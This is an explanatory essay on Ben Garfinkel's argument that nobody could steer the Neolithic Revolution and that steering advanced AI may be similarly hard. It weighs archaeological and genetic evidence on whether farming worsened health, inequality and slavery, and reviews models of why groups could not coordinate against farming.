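# Ben Garfinkel on the Neolithic Revolution and whether anyone can steer AI

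## What Garfinkel argues

The Neolithic Revolution was the shift from hunting and gathering to farming. It began in the Near East around 10,000 BC, took about five thousand years there, and happened independently in several other regions. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who has led the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), treats it and the Industrial Revolution as two of the closest precedents for what advanced AI might do to human societies. Farming changed almost everything about how people lived, partly for the worse, and Garfinkel doubts that anyone alive at the start could have made it turn out differently. If he is right, people today may have similar difficulty influencing the long-run results of AI.

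Garfinkel has made the argument mostly in talks and interviews, and it has changed over the years. He first based it on how little anyone can foresee. He later based it on competition between groups, so it would hold even for people with perfect foresight.

### Importance without leverage

The argument started as an objection to a simple case for working on AI that many people around Garfinkel believed. Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, raised the objection at a conference of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good. According to the case he described, an action matters most through its effects on future generations. Technology will make the future very different from the present, and AI looks likely to change it more than most technologies will, so working on AI must be a good way to influence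 the future. Garfinkel largely accepted the premises but denied that the conclusion follows.

Garfinkel argues that the case lacks leverage, his word for a chance to affect something that "could go one way or the other" and whose result will then last, for foreseeable good or ill, far into the future. A technology can be enormously important without offering such a chance. Garfinkel named electricity, the steam engine, the wheel and steel, and could hardly think of anything that someone present at the beginning of any of them might have done to make a lasting and foreseeable improvement. His main example was an Englishman in 1780 who wants industrialization to go well. The man might have improved conditions in one mill or one parish, but Garfinkel thought it "really not clear" that he could have done much that would foreseeably still be doing good today.

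Steering, then, means deliberately changing the lasting results of a transition in a direction that someone could foresee to be good. Temporary relief does not count, no matter how much it helps people. GovAI draws a similar line in choosing what to study. In Hear This Idea's *Ben Garfinkel on AI Governance*, a podcast interview that Fin Moorhouse and Luca Righetti released in May 2023, Garfinkel contrasted the dislocations of industrialization, which people dealt with over time, with the ways the world was still radically different afterward.

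Steering also requires contingency, the degree to which an outcome could have gone otherwise, given different choices or accidents. In the Hear This Idea interview, Garfinkel guesses that if the Cold War were replayed many times with slight changes at the start, one superpower would use nuclear weapons against the other in at least a tenth of the replays. So peace was contingent. It is harder to say whether it was contingent in a lasting way, because getting through one decade without a nuclear war doesn't remove the risk in the next. The longer the period considered, the harder it is to explain why any particular escape made a permanent difference.

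Even someone with real power over events can fail to steer them because they don't know which outcome would be better. Garfinkel discusses the example of Genghis Khan in *Fireside Chat*, a conversation from around 2020 with Markus Anderljung, then a project manager at GovAI. Garfinkel thinks that trying to stop Genghis Khan would have been ethically justified at the time. But the conquests also created trade networks, and their effect over many centuries may have been good, so someone who cared only about the far future would not have known which side to take. Garfinkel thinks the same is true of any century more than five hundred years ago. He concludes that people should generally work on problems for the sake of the present, unless they have a particular reason to think the distant effects are predictable.

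### The person in 10,000 BC

Garfinkel mentions the agricultural revolution only in passing in the 2018 talk. He developed it into a full example in a long interview with Howie Lempel for 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good. 80,000 Hours published the interview in July 2020, about nine months after the first recording session. In it, Garfinkel moved the thought experiment from England in 1780 to a person in 10,000 BC and listed what came after farming: states, hierarchy, more slavery, more disease, and living standards that seem to have fallen.

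The Neolithic example makes the argument harder to resist in one respect. A reader can much more easily imagine someone steering events in 1780, when there were parliaments, patents, newspapers and a written record of what people intended, than a hunter-gatherer doing so at the end of the last ice age.

Garfinkel explained the causes in more detail in the Hear This Idea interview. Farmers could get far more food from each unit of land and stay in one place, so populations grew much denser and people began to specialize in different kinds of work. Over time, states emerged, with political systems that had several levels of hierarchy. He then asked his listeners to imagine someone in the Near East in 10,000 BC who foresees all this, including giant empires and autocratic states several thousand years off. This person wants to prevent it, or at least to get "the good stuff without the bad stuff."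 Garfinkel said it is not at all clear what to do in that position.

Garfinkel says that slavery in recognizable forms "probably" became substantially more common, though he notes that this is contentious, and that people "probably" became sicker. He also says that violence between individuals probably went down, because states could more easily protect people from killing each other. In Anderljung and Garfinkel, he calls an overall assessment difficult, since some results were positive and others, such as slavery as a massive institution, disease, and hierarchies in place of decentralized decisions, were "very much not." He has not argued that humanity should have stayed with foraging, only that a transition this large brought a number of serious and long-lived harms, whatever else it brought.

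### Competition and drift

A few weeks after the 80,000 Hours interview, Garfinkel explained why the person in 10,000 BC was helpless. He was replying to a reader in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, a question-and-answer thread on a forum for effective altruists, and he gave two reasons why groups at the time would have had trouble steering the future.

Garfinkel argues that farming spread partly because the world was highly anarchic, in the international relations sense that no authority stood above the many separate communities to enforce agreements among them. These communities had divergent interests and little ability to coerce one another or make promises that others could rely on. If a practice gives an advantage to whoever adopts it, and there are enough independent groups, one of them will almost certainly adopt it at some point. The others must then copy it, lose influence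 or fall under the control of those who did. Garfinkel concludes that the emergence and gradual spread of farming societies was "close to inevitable" and depended little on what people wanted. There is some evidence that they often preferred foraging.

The other reason, which would apply even without competition, is that norms and institutions drift. A few religious and philosophical traditions have lasted a couple of thousand years in altered forms, but any given tradition is unlikely to last that long, and the odds were worse before writing. Garfinkel knows of no formal political institution that has largely persisted for more than a few thousand years. So even if a band of foragers had found a better way to organize farming, its descendants would have had to keep to it for longer than any constitution has lasted.

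In the 2023 Hear This Idea interview, Garfinkel based his argument almost entirely on competition. He said that settled farming states could probably, on average and without huge difficulty, expand onto land that foragers had held. He saw the same pattern in industrialization, where states that hesitated to industrialize became easier to colonize or to pressure in other ways. He added that coordinating against such pressure was unrealistic even if people could foresee the results. This is a stronger claim than the one about the Englishman in 1780, who struggled at least partly because he could not know what to aim for. It is also easier to test, because it depends on whether farming gave groups an advantage and whether groups were unable to coordinate to hold back.

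Moorhouse also noted in the same conversation that farming emerged independently about ten times around the world, which suggests that it did not depend on anybody's particular choice. He added that good and bad versions of the agricultural revolution are hard to tell apart, since in every version people learn to plant things and stay put. Garfinkel agreed with the general picture. The repetition is good evidence that farming was likely to appear somewhere, but weaker evidence about slavery or autocracy, which could in principle have followed farming in some places and not in others.

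### The argument in steps

Put together from these sources, the argument runs:

1. Farming changed how people produce what they live on.
2. Large and lasting social changes followed from it.
3. Many of those changes made life worse.
4. Nobody alive at the time could have prevented them.
5. AI that replaces most human labor would be a change of the same kind.
6. So we should doubt that anyone can steer its lasting effects.

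Garfinkel's conclusion depends on the claim that nobody could have prevented the changes farming brought, not on the claim that farming made life worse. The foragers of 10,000 BC would have had just as little influence over good results. Excavations can't directly settle whether anyone could have prevented the changes. The argument also rests on two cases at most, so it can raise doubts about whether people can steer AI but not prove that they are unable to. In the Hear This Idea interview, Garfinkel accordingly says only that it is "completely plausible" that people can do nothing about a number of the risks from AI.

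The comparison with AI is based on changes in production. Farming changed where food came from, industrialization replaced muscle and organic sources of energy with fossil fuels, and AI would make human cognitive labor much less valuable. In *The impact of artificial intelligence*, Garfinkel (2023) argues that if AI ultimately replaces human labor in most domains, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions are its closest analogues in world history. If AI falls short of that, he compares it with electricity and the digital computer, general purpose technologies whose effects typically arrived gradually and unevenly. In the forum thread, Garfinkel thought there was a good chance that the share of people in the labor force would eventually fall to nearly zero, though perhaps so slowly that no one could say which decade the change happened in.

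Elliot, the reader who prompted the reply about anarchy, had asked whether the analogy is weaker the faster the AI transition happens. If the first AI system with general human-level abilities became more powerful than the rest of the world, anyone who had influenced its properties would have an enormous effect on the future. Garfinkel agreed, and gave two ways in which AI could break the pattern. Sudden and centralized progress might make one political community far stronger than all others, which would make the world less anarchic. Values and institutions might also be more stable once machines run most things with almost no human involvement. The first change would reduce competition and the second would reduce drift, the two obstacles that foragers faced. Both would also give a great deal of influence to whichever group controlled the design and use of the systems, and the argument gives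 no reason to think that this group would use it well.

A questioner at the 2018 talk argued that AI differs in kind from a steam engine because it solves problems. Garfinkel partly shared the intuition. He found it fairly plausible that, over a very long span, people might hand more and more responsibility to machines until they could no longer take it back. But he did not expect them to reach that point anytime soon, and if the handover took a thousand years, he was not optimistic that work today could do much to shape it.

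### A reason to doubt and a reason to try

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Garfinkel uses the Neolithic Revolution as a reason to doubt that people have leverage over great transitions and, at another point, as a reason to want some, because it shows that such transitions do not always turn out well. Anderljung and Garfinkel use it mainly in the second way. Garfinkel says there that if capital replaces human labor, the effects may not be exactly what we want, and that one can worry about this without imagining an accident with a powerful machine. He links this worry to structural risk, an idea he credits to Allan Dafoe, who was setting up GovAI when Garfinkel entered the field. The danger is that structural forces push the world somewhere disappointing without any single disaster. Garfinkel illustrates this with the Neolithic Revolution.

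The two uses are compatible, because the stakes of a transition can be very high while the chance of changing it is very low. Whether to try depends on both. In the forum thread, Garfinkel wrote that, "controlling for tractability," improving the future is probably more important than avoiding human extinction, because the gap between a mediocre future and the best possible one is probably vast. That ranking leaves aside how hard each task is, and the Neolithic case is an argument that improving the future may be very hard.

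Despite this doubt, Garfinkel ended the 2018 talk by calling himself fairly optimistic about AI safety and governance as areas to work in. He reasoned that no other cause offers much assurance of long-term impact either, and that probably fewer than a hundred people were then working on the technical and governance problems with the very long term in view. Two years later, he thought that some amount of technical research, perhaps a very large amount, would be enough to make AI systems safe. But he thought that avoiding some of the bad conditions a society might settle into permanently could take international institutions far stronger than any that have existed, and that there might be structural barriers no amount of research or insight could overcome. On that view, research is least likely to prevent the harms most like those that followed farming.

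## Did farming make life worse?

The view that farming harmed the people who took it up goes back largely to studies of ancient skeletons in the 1980s. Jared Diamond, then at the medical school of the University of California, Los Angeles, brought it to a wide audience in *The Worst Mistake in the History of the Human Race* (1987). He disputed the assumption that foragers switched because farming gave them more food for less work, noting that one group of Kalahari foragers spent only 12 to 19 hours a week getting food. But he admitted that living foragers may tell us little about the distant past, because they have had farmers as neighbors for thousands of years. He therefore relied mainly on bones.

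In Greece and Turkey, men averaged 5 feet 9 inches and women 5 feet 5 toward the end of the last ice age. By 3000 BC, men averaged 5 feet 3 and women 5 feet. At Dickson Mounds in Illinois, where archaeologists had excavated about 800 skeletons, people took up intensive maize farming around AD 1150. George Armelagos and his colleagues found that the farmers had nearly 50 percent more enamel defects than their predecessors, a sign of childhood malnutrition. The farmers also had four times as much of a bone condition associated with anemia and three times as many bone lesions from infection. Armelagos estimated that life expectancy at birth fell from about 26 years to 19.

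Armelagos and Mark Nathan Cohen had edited a book of such comparisons in 1984, *Paleopathology at the Origins of Agriculture*. Its contributors covered nineteen regions before, during and after the switch, but concentrated on North America. Much of the original evidence therefore comes from places and times far from the Near East of 10,000 BC.

### Height and health

Children who are often hungry or ill grow less, so adult height gives a rough record of childhood health. Researchers have found that farmers were shorter than foragers in many places. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* lists 14 analyses in which height declined, along with some regional exceptions. But height also depends on genes, and many of Europe's first farmers were migrants with different ancestry from the local foragers. According to *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia*,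 European foragers were genetically tall, and genetic height dropped sharply when farming arrived. Some of the decline in the skeletons could therefore reflect a change of population rather than diet.

Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, tried to separate the two. They studied 167 prehistoric Europeans who lived between about 38,000 and 2,400 years ago, using DNA and a height estimate from the long bones for each person. They calculated a polygenic score from the DNA, which adds up many small genetic effects on height that other researchers had measured in modern Europeans. They then checked whether people in each period were taller or shorter than their scores predicted.

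Relative to earlier foragers, Neolithic people were 3.82 cm shorter than expected. If there were no real difference, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in 25 (P = 0.040). When Marciniak and colleagues also adjusted for overall genetic ancestry, the gap shrank to 2.82 cm, which is more easily explained by chance (P = 0.12). They consider this second adjustment too strong, because it partly double-counts genes already included in the polygenic score, but they still advise caution. The comparison used 23 foragers and 46 Neolithic people, and the score explains only about 8 percent of the variation in height. Even the larger gap is far smaller than the six inches (about 15 cm) that Diamond reported for men in Greece and Turkey.

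The timing also complicates the idea that farming simply made people smaller. Body size was already falling in many regions before anyone there farmed, according to *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans*. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* examined 383 skeletons from the central Mediterranean and found that height fell long before farming, then fell faster, and reached its low about 6,500 years ago. The kind of farming also mattered. Stock, Pomeroy and colleagues (2023) compared 3,507 skeletons from 366 sites in *Long-term trends in human body size track regional variation in subsistence transitions*. Between 7,000 and 2,000 years ago, people became taller and heavier in regions where many adults had evolved the ability to digest milk, against the trend elsewhere, according to Western University's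 summary of the study, *Milk consumption increased ancient human body size, finds study* (2023).

Bone lesions are harder to interpret than height. In *From Optimism to Opportunity*, McFadden, Anderson and colleagues (2026) review a problem called the Osteological Paradox, which has troubled researchers since 1992. If everyone who catches an infection dies within a week, their bones will look healthy, because lesions take time to form. If a later, hardier population survives the same infection for years, its bones will show lesions, so it will look less healthy than the earlier population even though it was healthier.

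Ages at death can also mislead. A fast-growing population has many small children and so buries many of them, which lowers the average age in its cemetery even if nobody's risk of dying has changed. Diamond himself thought that farming women had more babies than foragers did, so part of the drop from 26 to 19 years at Dickson Mounds may reflect extra births.

Early farmers in Europe probably grew up somewhat hungrier or sicker than the foragers before them, but the evidence doesn't support a collapse in health on the scale Diamond described.

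### Infections from animals

Ancient DNA gives more direct evidence about disease. In *The spatiotemporal distribution of human pathogens in ancient Eurasia*, Sikora, Canteri and colleagues (2025) searched the remains of 1,313 people, spread over 37,000 years, for DNA from bacteria, viruses and parasites. The earliest zoonotic pathogens they detected, which people catch from animals, date from about 6,500 years ago. Detections became regular about 6,000 years ago and peaked around 5,000 years ago.

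The rise came more than five thousand years after farming began in the Near East. Sikora and colleagues link it to the spread of livestock herding and note that it peaked as herders migrated from the Eurasian steppe. Their earliest cases of plague date from about 5,700 to 5,300 years ago and already range from western Russia to Lake Baikal in Siberia.

The lag is probably shorter than it looks. The method works best for infections that put a lot of microbes into the blood, and it found no tuberculosis. It also couldn't reliably identify brucellosis, a disease people catch from livestock, although *Paleopathology Meets Public Health* mentions an 8,000-year-old sheep that carried the bacterium. Sikora and colleagues think people caught some diseases from animals before 6,500 years ago. Their dates therefore show when such infections became common enough to find.

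Foragers had infections too. Sikora and colleagues found hepatitis B in a Siberian forager who lived almost 10,000 years ago, and probable diphtheria in a Russian one from more than 11,000 years ago. Diamond wrote that tuberculosis did not appear until after farming began, and many researchers used to think that the human form descended from the cattle form. Genetic analysis has ruled that out, according to *The Changing Disease-Scape in the Third Epidemiological Transition*, and the human form may be older. Disease is still one of the better-supported harms on Garfinkel's list, but most of the direct evidence concerns people who lived thousands of years after the first farmers.

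### Why more food need not mean better-fed people

People who grew more food could still end up shorter. The usual explanation comes from Thomas Malthus, the English economist who argued that population tends to grow until it uses up any gain in food.

Suppose a valley yields 1,000 rations and feeds 100 people at 10 rations each, which is just enough for births to balance deaths. Then its people learn to farm, and the yield doubles. At first everyone has 20 rations, so more children survive and the population grows. Growth stops when there are 200 people with 10 rations each, the same amount each person had before farming.

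Settled life can make the result worse. Forager mothers have to carry each child until it can keep up with the band, and Diamond put the usual gap between their births at about four years, compared with two for many farming women. With more births, the population keeps growing at ration levels that would once have held it steady. If growth now stops only at 9 rations per person, the valley ends up with about 222 people (2,000 divided by 9), each eating less than the original 100 did.

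Extra deaths, by contrast, leave more food per person. If crowding and livestock spread disease, births and deaths might balance at 11 rations, and the valley would hold about 182 people. They would eat better than the foragers did but be ill more often. So we can't work out from the Malthusian mechanism alone whether farmers ate worse than foragers, because that depends on whether farming raised births or deaths by more.

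In the central Mediterranean study, researchers found signs that population grew and births came closer together as farming arrived, at about the time that bodies were getting smaller. They suggest that people's bodies may have put energy into reproduction that would otherwise have gone into growth or fighting infection. On that reading, short skeletons are partly a result of larger families, and are a poor measure of how hungry people were.

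### Inequality and rulers

Diamond argued that foragers could have no kings because they had little stored food for anyone to seize, and that farming made a ruling class possible. Archaeologists can now test part of this argument by comparing house sizes. Houses are a convenient proxy for household wealth because they last and turn up almost everywhere, according to the Santa Fe Institute's overview of a large project on the subject. Researchers measure the spread of sizes within a settlement with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all houses are the same size and approaches 1 when one household has nearly all the space.

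Kohler, Bogaard and Ortman (2025) and their colleagues applied this to more than 1,100 sites and 47,000 residences, covering over 10,000 years. In *Economic inequality is fueled by population scale, land-limited production, and settlement hierarchies*, they report that lasting inequality typically appeared more than a thousand years after people began to cultivate plants. It was associated with farming in which land was scarcer than labor, and with the growth of networks in which larger settlements ranked above smaller ones. Families can pass down land much more easily than physical strength, so scarce land lets differences in wealth build up over generations.

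House sizes measure wealth better than they measure power. Gary Feinman, an archaeologist at the Field Museum in Chicago, has studied both. In Scientific American's *What archaeology reveals about the rise of all-powerful rulers*, he describes a study his team published in March 2026. The team scored 40 archaeological and historical cases on up to 27 signs of how people were governed, such as whether public art glorified a single ruler and whether ordinary people had open places to gather. Population size explained only about a quarter of the variation in how autocratic a society was. The house-size research gave a similar figure for inequality.

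Some early cities show no sign of a dominant ruler. Teotihuacan, near modern Mexico City, had wide plazas and murals of unnamed officials in procession. Archaeologists tunneled under its three largest pyramids and found offerings and sacrificial victims but no royal tomb, whereas many of the great Maya temples served as tombs for kings. Luke Kemp, on the podcast The Great Simplification (2025), gives the example of Mohenjo-daro in the Indus Valley, which may have had 40,000 people and had no visible dominance hierarchy. A lack of palaces is weaker evidence of how a city was governed than a surviving constitution would be, but it makes it hard to claim that farming led to autocracy everywhere.

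The crop may have mattered as much as farming itself. In *The Origin of the State* (2022), the economists Joram Mayshar, Omer Moav and Luigi Pascali argue that cereals led to states because they are easy to tax. Grain ripens at a predictable time and keeps for months, so a tax collector can see it and carry it off. Cassava can stay in the ground until a family needs it and rots soon after they dig it up. A region that depends on root crops may therefore be as productive as one that grows grain and still never support a state.

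Kit Opie and Quentin Atkinson tested related ideas in 2025, using family trees of languages to infer the order in which societies around the world adopted various practices. They found that grain growing tended to come before states, while intensive agriculture, such as irrigation, was about as likely to result from state formation as to cause it. Inferring events from family trees is less reliable than dating them from archaeological remains, but the finding fits the tax argument better than the idea that any food surplus would be enough for states to form.

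A state funded by taxes need not be an autocracy. Feinman thinks that rulers who collect a little from many farmers have to keep them willing to contribute, since the farmers can move away. He expects autocracy where rulers can monopolize something, such as a trade route, a mine or the labor of slaves. If he is right, grain helps explain why states appeared, but how concentrated power became within them depended on how rulers funded the state. A weaker form of Garfinkel's general claim still holds. Farming allowed populations to grow, and larger populations gave would-be autocrats more opportunities, but the outcome varied widely from place to place.

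### Slavery, gender and violence

There is much less evidence for the other social harms. In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel mentioned slavery and said that farming also seems to have divided men's and women's roles more sharply. Nobody can count the slaves of 10,000 BC, because a skeleton may show hard labor or a violent death but rarely whether the person was free, and written records begin only with states.

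Large-scale slavery is well documented in some of those states. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Why Rome actually fell*, the historian Kyle Harper discusses Rome as a massive slave society. But Rome existed some ten thousand years after the first Near Eastern farmers. Slavery also didn't require farming, since some fishing and foraging peoples on the Pacific coast of North America kept slaves. The safest claim is that large states held far more people in slavery than any forager band could have.

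On gender, Diamond pointed to the strain of more frequent pregnancies and to Chilean mummies from around AD 1000, among whom more women than men had bone lesions from infection. He gave no comparable figures for foragers, so the mummies can't show that farming caused this difference. Work is slightly easier to study, because some living groups both farm and forage. *Contemporary small-scale subsistence populations offer unique insights into human musculoskeletal health* reports that among the Agta of the Philippines, people who spend more time farming have less leisure. It also notes that children in farming societies generally start work earlier.

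In a reply to Diamond, Equitable Growth's *Agriculture the Worst Mistake in the History of the Human Race* accepts that farming brought more inequality and domination, but does not conclude whether life got better or worse overall. It considers it unclear whether foragers suffered less murder, rape or enslavement of women. Farmers have fixed addresses and must deal with the same neighbors repeatedly, which gives them a reason to behave.

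Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, has similarly mixed views. On his blog Cold Takes, he guesses that quality of life "declined noticeably" when agriculture arrived, and that more people probably lived under intense hierarchy and even slavery. He also stresses that most useful data on quality of life go back only to about 1700. In other posts, he doubts that forager life was as good as its admirers believe, and concludes that relations between the sexes seem to have been bad before agriculture. There isn't much evidence that farming sharpened gender roles or increased violence. There is more evidence that slavery grew, but most of it comes from early states.

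### Worse for whom, and for how long

"Worse" can refer to the first farmers or to people who lived under states thousands of years later. The first farmers may have gained. Diamond thought they had abundant food until their population caught up with the supply, and according to the studies of disease and house size, most of the damage came much later. People who lived under states had more reason to complain. In Greek tombs at Mycenae, from about 1500 BC, royal skeletons were two or three inches taller than those of commoners and had better teeth. Someone in 10,000 BC who wanted to prevent the harms would mostly have been protecting very distant descendants.

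The answer also depends on whether we count average or total wellbeing. Diamond estimated that farmers lived about a hundred times as densely as foragers. In the valley with 222 people, the average ration has fallen by a tenth while the population has more than doubled. That is a loss if only the average quality of life matters, but someone who thinks extra lives add value, provided they are worth living, could consider it an improvement. We can't settle that disagreement with evidence from skeletons.

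Some of the harms faded long before industrialization. Marciniak and colleagues found that Europeans regained height, relative to the height predicted from their genes, through the Copper, Bronze and Iron Ages. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016) describes a gradual recovery that took 6,000 years, based on 407 skeletons from Central and Southeast Europe. But the recovery was patchy. In Marciniak's sample, 12 of 13 Bronze Age skeletons still showed at least one sign of early-life stress, compared with 14 of 18 Neolithic ones.

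Karnofsky dates the broad improvement in human life to roughly the last two hundred years. If he is right, the harms of farming lasted for most of ten thousand years and then largely ended, at least for the average person. Preventing those harms would have been an enormous achievement, even if not a permanent one, because they lasted far longer than any institution Garfinkel knows of. It is much harder to argue that farming made life permanently worse, because the proper comparison is with a world that never took up farming, which would almost certainly not have industrialized either.

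## Why nobody could steer the change to farming

A person in 10,000 BC who wanted farming to turn out better would have had to foresee what it would lead to, have some way to change that, get rival groups to agree, and make the agreement last for thousands of years. Garfinkel doubts that foragers could have done all this, mostly because of the last two requirements.

### Foresight and means

Foragers knew enough to farm. In *The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution and the Origins of Private Property*, Bowles and Choi (2019) quote the archaeologist Kent Flannery, who knew of no human group that didn't know plants grow from seeds. But nobody could have known that planting would lead to empires, and the change was too slow to give people much warning. In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow say the transition took 3,000 years in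 northern China, 3,000 to 4,000 in the Middle East and 5,000 in Mexico. At 25 years per generation, even the shortest transition took 120 generations.

The person in Garfinkel's thought experiment has foresight, and could do quite a lot with it within their own band. Bowles and Choi describe two men among the Batek, who were foragers in Malaysia about half a century ago. The men had found cultivated rice nearby and tried planting some, but the other Batek harvested it. Because custom required people to share any large haul of food, the two men had to share the crop with everyone, and they gave up. A sharing custom can thus stop farming inside a group even if nobody intends it to, but it doesn't stop neighboring groups from farming.

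### Rival groups

Foragers couldn't steer the change to farming because they faced both anarchy and competitive pressure. Anarchy is the lack of any authority above the groups, and competitive pressure is the tendency of groups with a more productive or more powerful practice to displace or absorb the others. Without competitive pressure, independent groups could have gone their own ways, and even with it, a higher authority could have forbidden farming, as governments forbid profitable kinds of pollution. Garfinkel remarked in the Hear This Idea interview that people "couldn't really have had a conference" about never developing intensive agriculture.

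Allan Dafoe, who founded GovAI, uses the same mechanism to defend a form of technological determinism, the view that technology shapes societies more than their choices shape technology. He told 80,000 Hours in a 2025 interview that military and economic competition "forces us through" the door that critics of determinism say technology merely opens. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad make the related argument that states adopt technology faster when they fear attack or coercion.

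In *Property Rights, Warfare and the Neolithic Transition* (2010), the economists Rowthorn and Seabright model how this could have happened with farming. Two groups divide their labor among hunting, farming and warfare, which here means stealing food and guarding it. Foragers under attack can disappear into the forest, but farmers have houses and stored food to lose, so they put more labor into defense. Their walls and fighters also make them more dangerous to their neighbors.

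In one numerical example, a small improvement in farming becomes available to two neighboring groups. If only one group adopts it, that group gains 2.51 units of consumption and its neighbor loses 2.87. If both adopt it, each loses 0.36. Adopting is the better choice whatever the neighbor does, because a group gains 2.51 instead of nothing if the neighbor abstains, and loses 0.36 instead of 2.87 if the neighbor adopts. Both groups therefore adopt, and both end up poorer than if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises even if each group knows all these outcomes in advance.

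The example comes from the most extreme of four settings that Rowthorn and Seabright plot. Two milder settings produce the same trap until farming becomes productive enough to outweigh the resources spent on defense, and in the mildest setting farming never makes anyone poorer. The model also leaves out repeated dealings between neighbors. Two groups that deal with each other for generations can punish each other for broken promises, though this gets harder as the number of groups rises.

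It is unclear whether early farmers spent so much on defense. Rowthorn and Seabright point to Jericho's walls and the great ditch its people cut into rock without metal tools, but the archaeologist Ofer Bar-Yosef has argued that the walls were built to keep out floods. Graeber and Wengrow think that war mattered little in early farming societies and trade mattered more. The historian Walter Scheidel replies, in *Resetting History's Dial?* (2022), that durable trade goods are easier for archaeologists to find than evidence of small-scale raiding.

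### A ban that lasts

In the Hear This Idea interview, Garfinkel imagines that foragers somehow agree not to farm and keep to the ban for 5,000 years. If coordination then breaks down, "maybe eventually someone starts planting some things," and the ban has only delayed farming. To prevent it, people would have to hold off more or less forever.

An illustrative calculation, which is not Garfinkel's, shows how demanding this is. Suppose 100 groups agree to a ban, and each has a 0.1 percent chance per century of breaking it. Over 50 centuries that makes 5,000 chances for a breach, and the probability that none occurs is 0.999^5000, or about 0.7 percent. For even odds of success, each group could break the ban only about once in 720,000 years on average, which is longer than our species has existed.

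The calculation assumes that the groups act independently and that a single breach ends the ban. The second assumption is too strict, because people started farming and then stopped several times. At Ohalo II, in what is now Israel, settled foragers grew wild cereals 23,000 years ago and then apparently gave it up. Bowles and Choi report that archaeologists have found nothing comparable in the area from the next 8,000 years. If only one breach in ten led to lasting farming, the ban in the illustration would have about a 61 percent chance of surviving.

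But the world had far more than 100 groups. Bowles and Choi estimate that there were tens of thousands at the end of the last ice age, and think that farming emerged independently among them at most a dozen times. Rowthorn and Seabright count at least seven. So farming was very likely to emerge somewhere, even though any particular group was very unlikely to invent it. If we would expect twelve lasting starts without a ban, a ban that prevented nine in ten of them would still leave 1.2 on average. If these came at random, at least one would occur about 70 percent of the time.

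Nearly all the separate starts of farming followed the same warming of the climate, so they were not entirely independent. That makes farming look less inevitable over the whole history of our species, but more inevitable for people living after the ice age, who could not change the climate.

### How farmers spread

Ancient DNA shows that the early farmers in most of Europe descended mainly from people in Anatolia, in present-day Turkey, rather than from local foragers. Forager ancestry persisted, and in several regions it later increased as the populations mixed. So farming reached much of Europe because farmers moved there, not because local foragers chose to take it up. In the podcast episode *Why Humans Survived and Smarter Species Didn't*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes a similar expansion in Africa that began about 5,000 years ago.

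DNA can show whose descendants filled a region, but not how they came to fill it. The archaeologist Stephen Shennan, whom Heller quotes in *Farmers, Evolution, Property Rights*, thinks farming spread because it let people raise more children by settling new land. Others put more weight on fighting. Guive Assadi, a researcher at GovAI, combines the two explanations in Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, saying that farmers got more food from each unit of land, so their numbers grew faster and they could outfight foragers. Both explanations involve competitive pressure in Garfinkel's sense, which could have spread farming even if nobody preferred it. Assadi admits that there is no written record of early farmers saying they would rather have foraged.

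Bowles and Choi think farming depended on private property. They doubt the most obvious explanation for its success, that it produced more food per hour of work. If it had, they argue, far more groups would have taken it up on their own once the climate allowed. Without private property, anyone may claim a share of a harvest, so nobody has much reason to plant, as the Batek men discovered. A person who claims a field gains little unless enough other people respect such claims, so one family can't start the custom alone. Farming in turn makes property easier to establish, because it is much clearer who owns a stored crop than who owns a herd of wild gazelle.

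In earlier work, Bowles and Choi proposed that farming and property evolved together, but by 2019 they thought it more likely that property came first, among settled foragers at unusually rich sites. At Huaca Prieta on the coast of Peru, people probably owned their nets and stores of fish before they extended the same rights to crops. Once people combined farming, property and settled life, this way of living "out-reproduced" foraging, and the states that later grew out of it had a decisive military advantage.

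As Garfinkel argued in the forum thread, some group did take up farming and put the rest under pressure. But in Bowles and Choi's account, farming gave no advantage to a group without the right customs, which most groups lacked. The pressure became hard to resist only after a few groups had both farming and the right customs.

The historian Ian Morris extends determinism from what people do to what they believe. In 80,000 Hours' *Ian Morris on what big-picture history teaches us*, he argues that values follow energy capture, or how a society gets its food and fuel. Foragers tend to resent anyone who gives orders, while farming societies tend to regard kings and slavery as natural. Garfinkel supposes that a forager's wish to avoid hierarchy would have drifted over the generations. If Morris is right, farming would have pushed it in one direction, until descendants approved of the hierarchy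 their ancestors had feared. But some farming societies governed themselves through councils, so this is at most a tendency.

### Societies that refused

Graeber and Wengrow reject most of this account. They argue that people in the past experimented with social arrangements far more freely than is usually assumed, and that today's hierarchy was never inevitable. For thousands of years, early farmers also hunted, fished and gathered, and could move in and out of farming without depending on it. In Britain, people largely abandoned cereals before the time of Stonehenge and went back to gathering hazelnuts, though they kept their cattle. Graeber and Wengrow also say that foragers in California knew about maize farming and chose not to adopt it.

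Graeber and Wengrow make the same case about institutions. Some foragers gathered in large, organized communities for one season and scattered into small bands for the next, so they knew more than one political system from experience. Northern Californians largely rejected slavery although their neighbors up the Pacific coast practiced it, and Graeber and Wengrow read this as a deliberate moral choice. At Teotihuacan, around AD 300, people stopped building pyramids, desecrated the grandest temple and put up stone apartment compounds for ordinary residents. Graeber and Wengrow also identify 15 to 20 regions where people domesticated plants or animals independently, and find no straight path from farming to the state in any of them. Maas makes a compatible argument in *No True Scotland*. Premodern societies' technologies diverged in surprising ways, which he takes as a sign that there were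 probably more workable paths than we assume.

In its strongest form, this argument is a serious problem for Garfinkel. If people repeatedly saw an alternative, chose it and lived by it for centuries, then they were not carried along by forces nobody could resist.

Scheidel agrees that farming came slowly and that some groups gave it up, but he denies that this changes the long-run result: "Even a trap that was slow in closing was, in the end, a trap." Population growth helped close the trap, because a region full of farmers can no longer feed itself by foraging. All the earliest large-scale societies arose in areas where domestication had begun early. In the areas that never produced such a society, the local crops stored badly, were hard for rulers to seize, or yielded little. By about 2,000 years ago, up to three quarters of humanity lived in four Eurasian empires.

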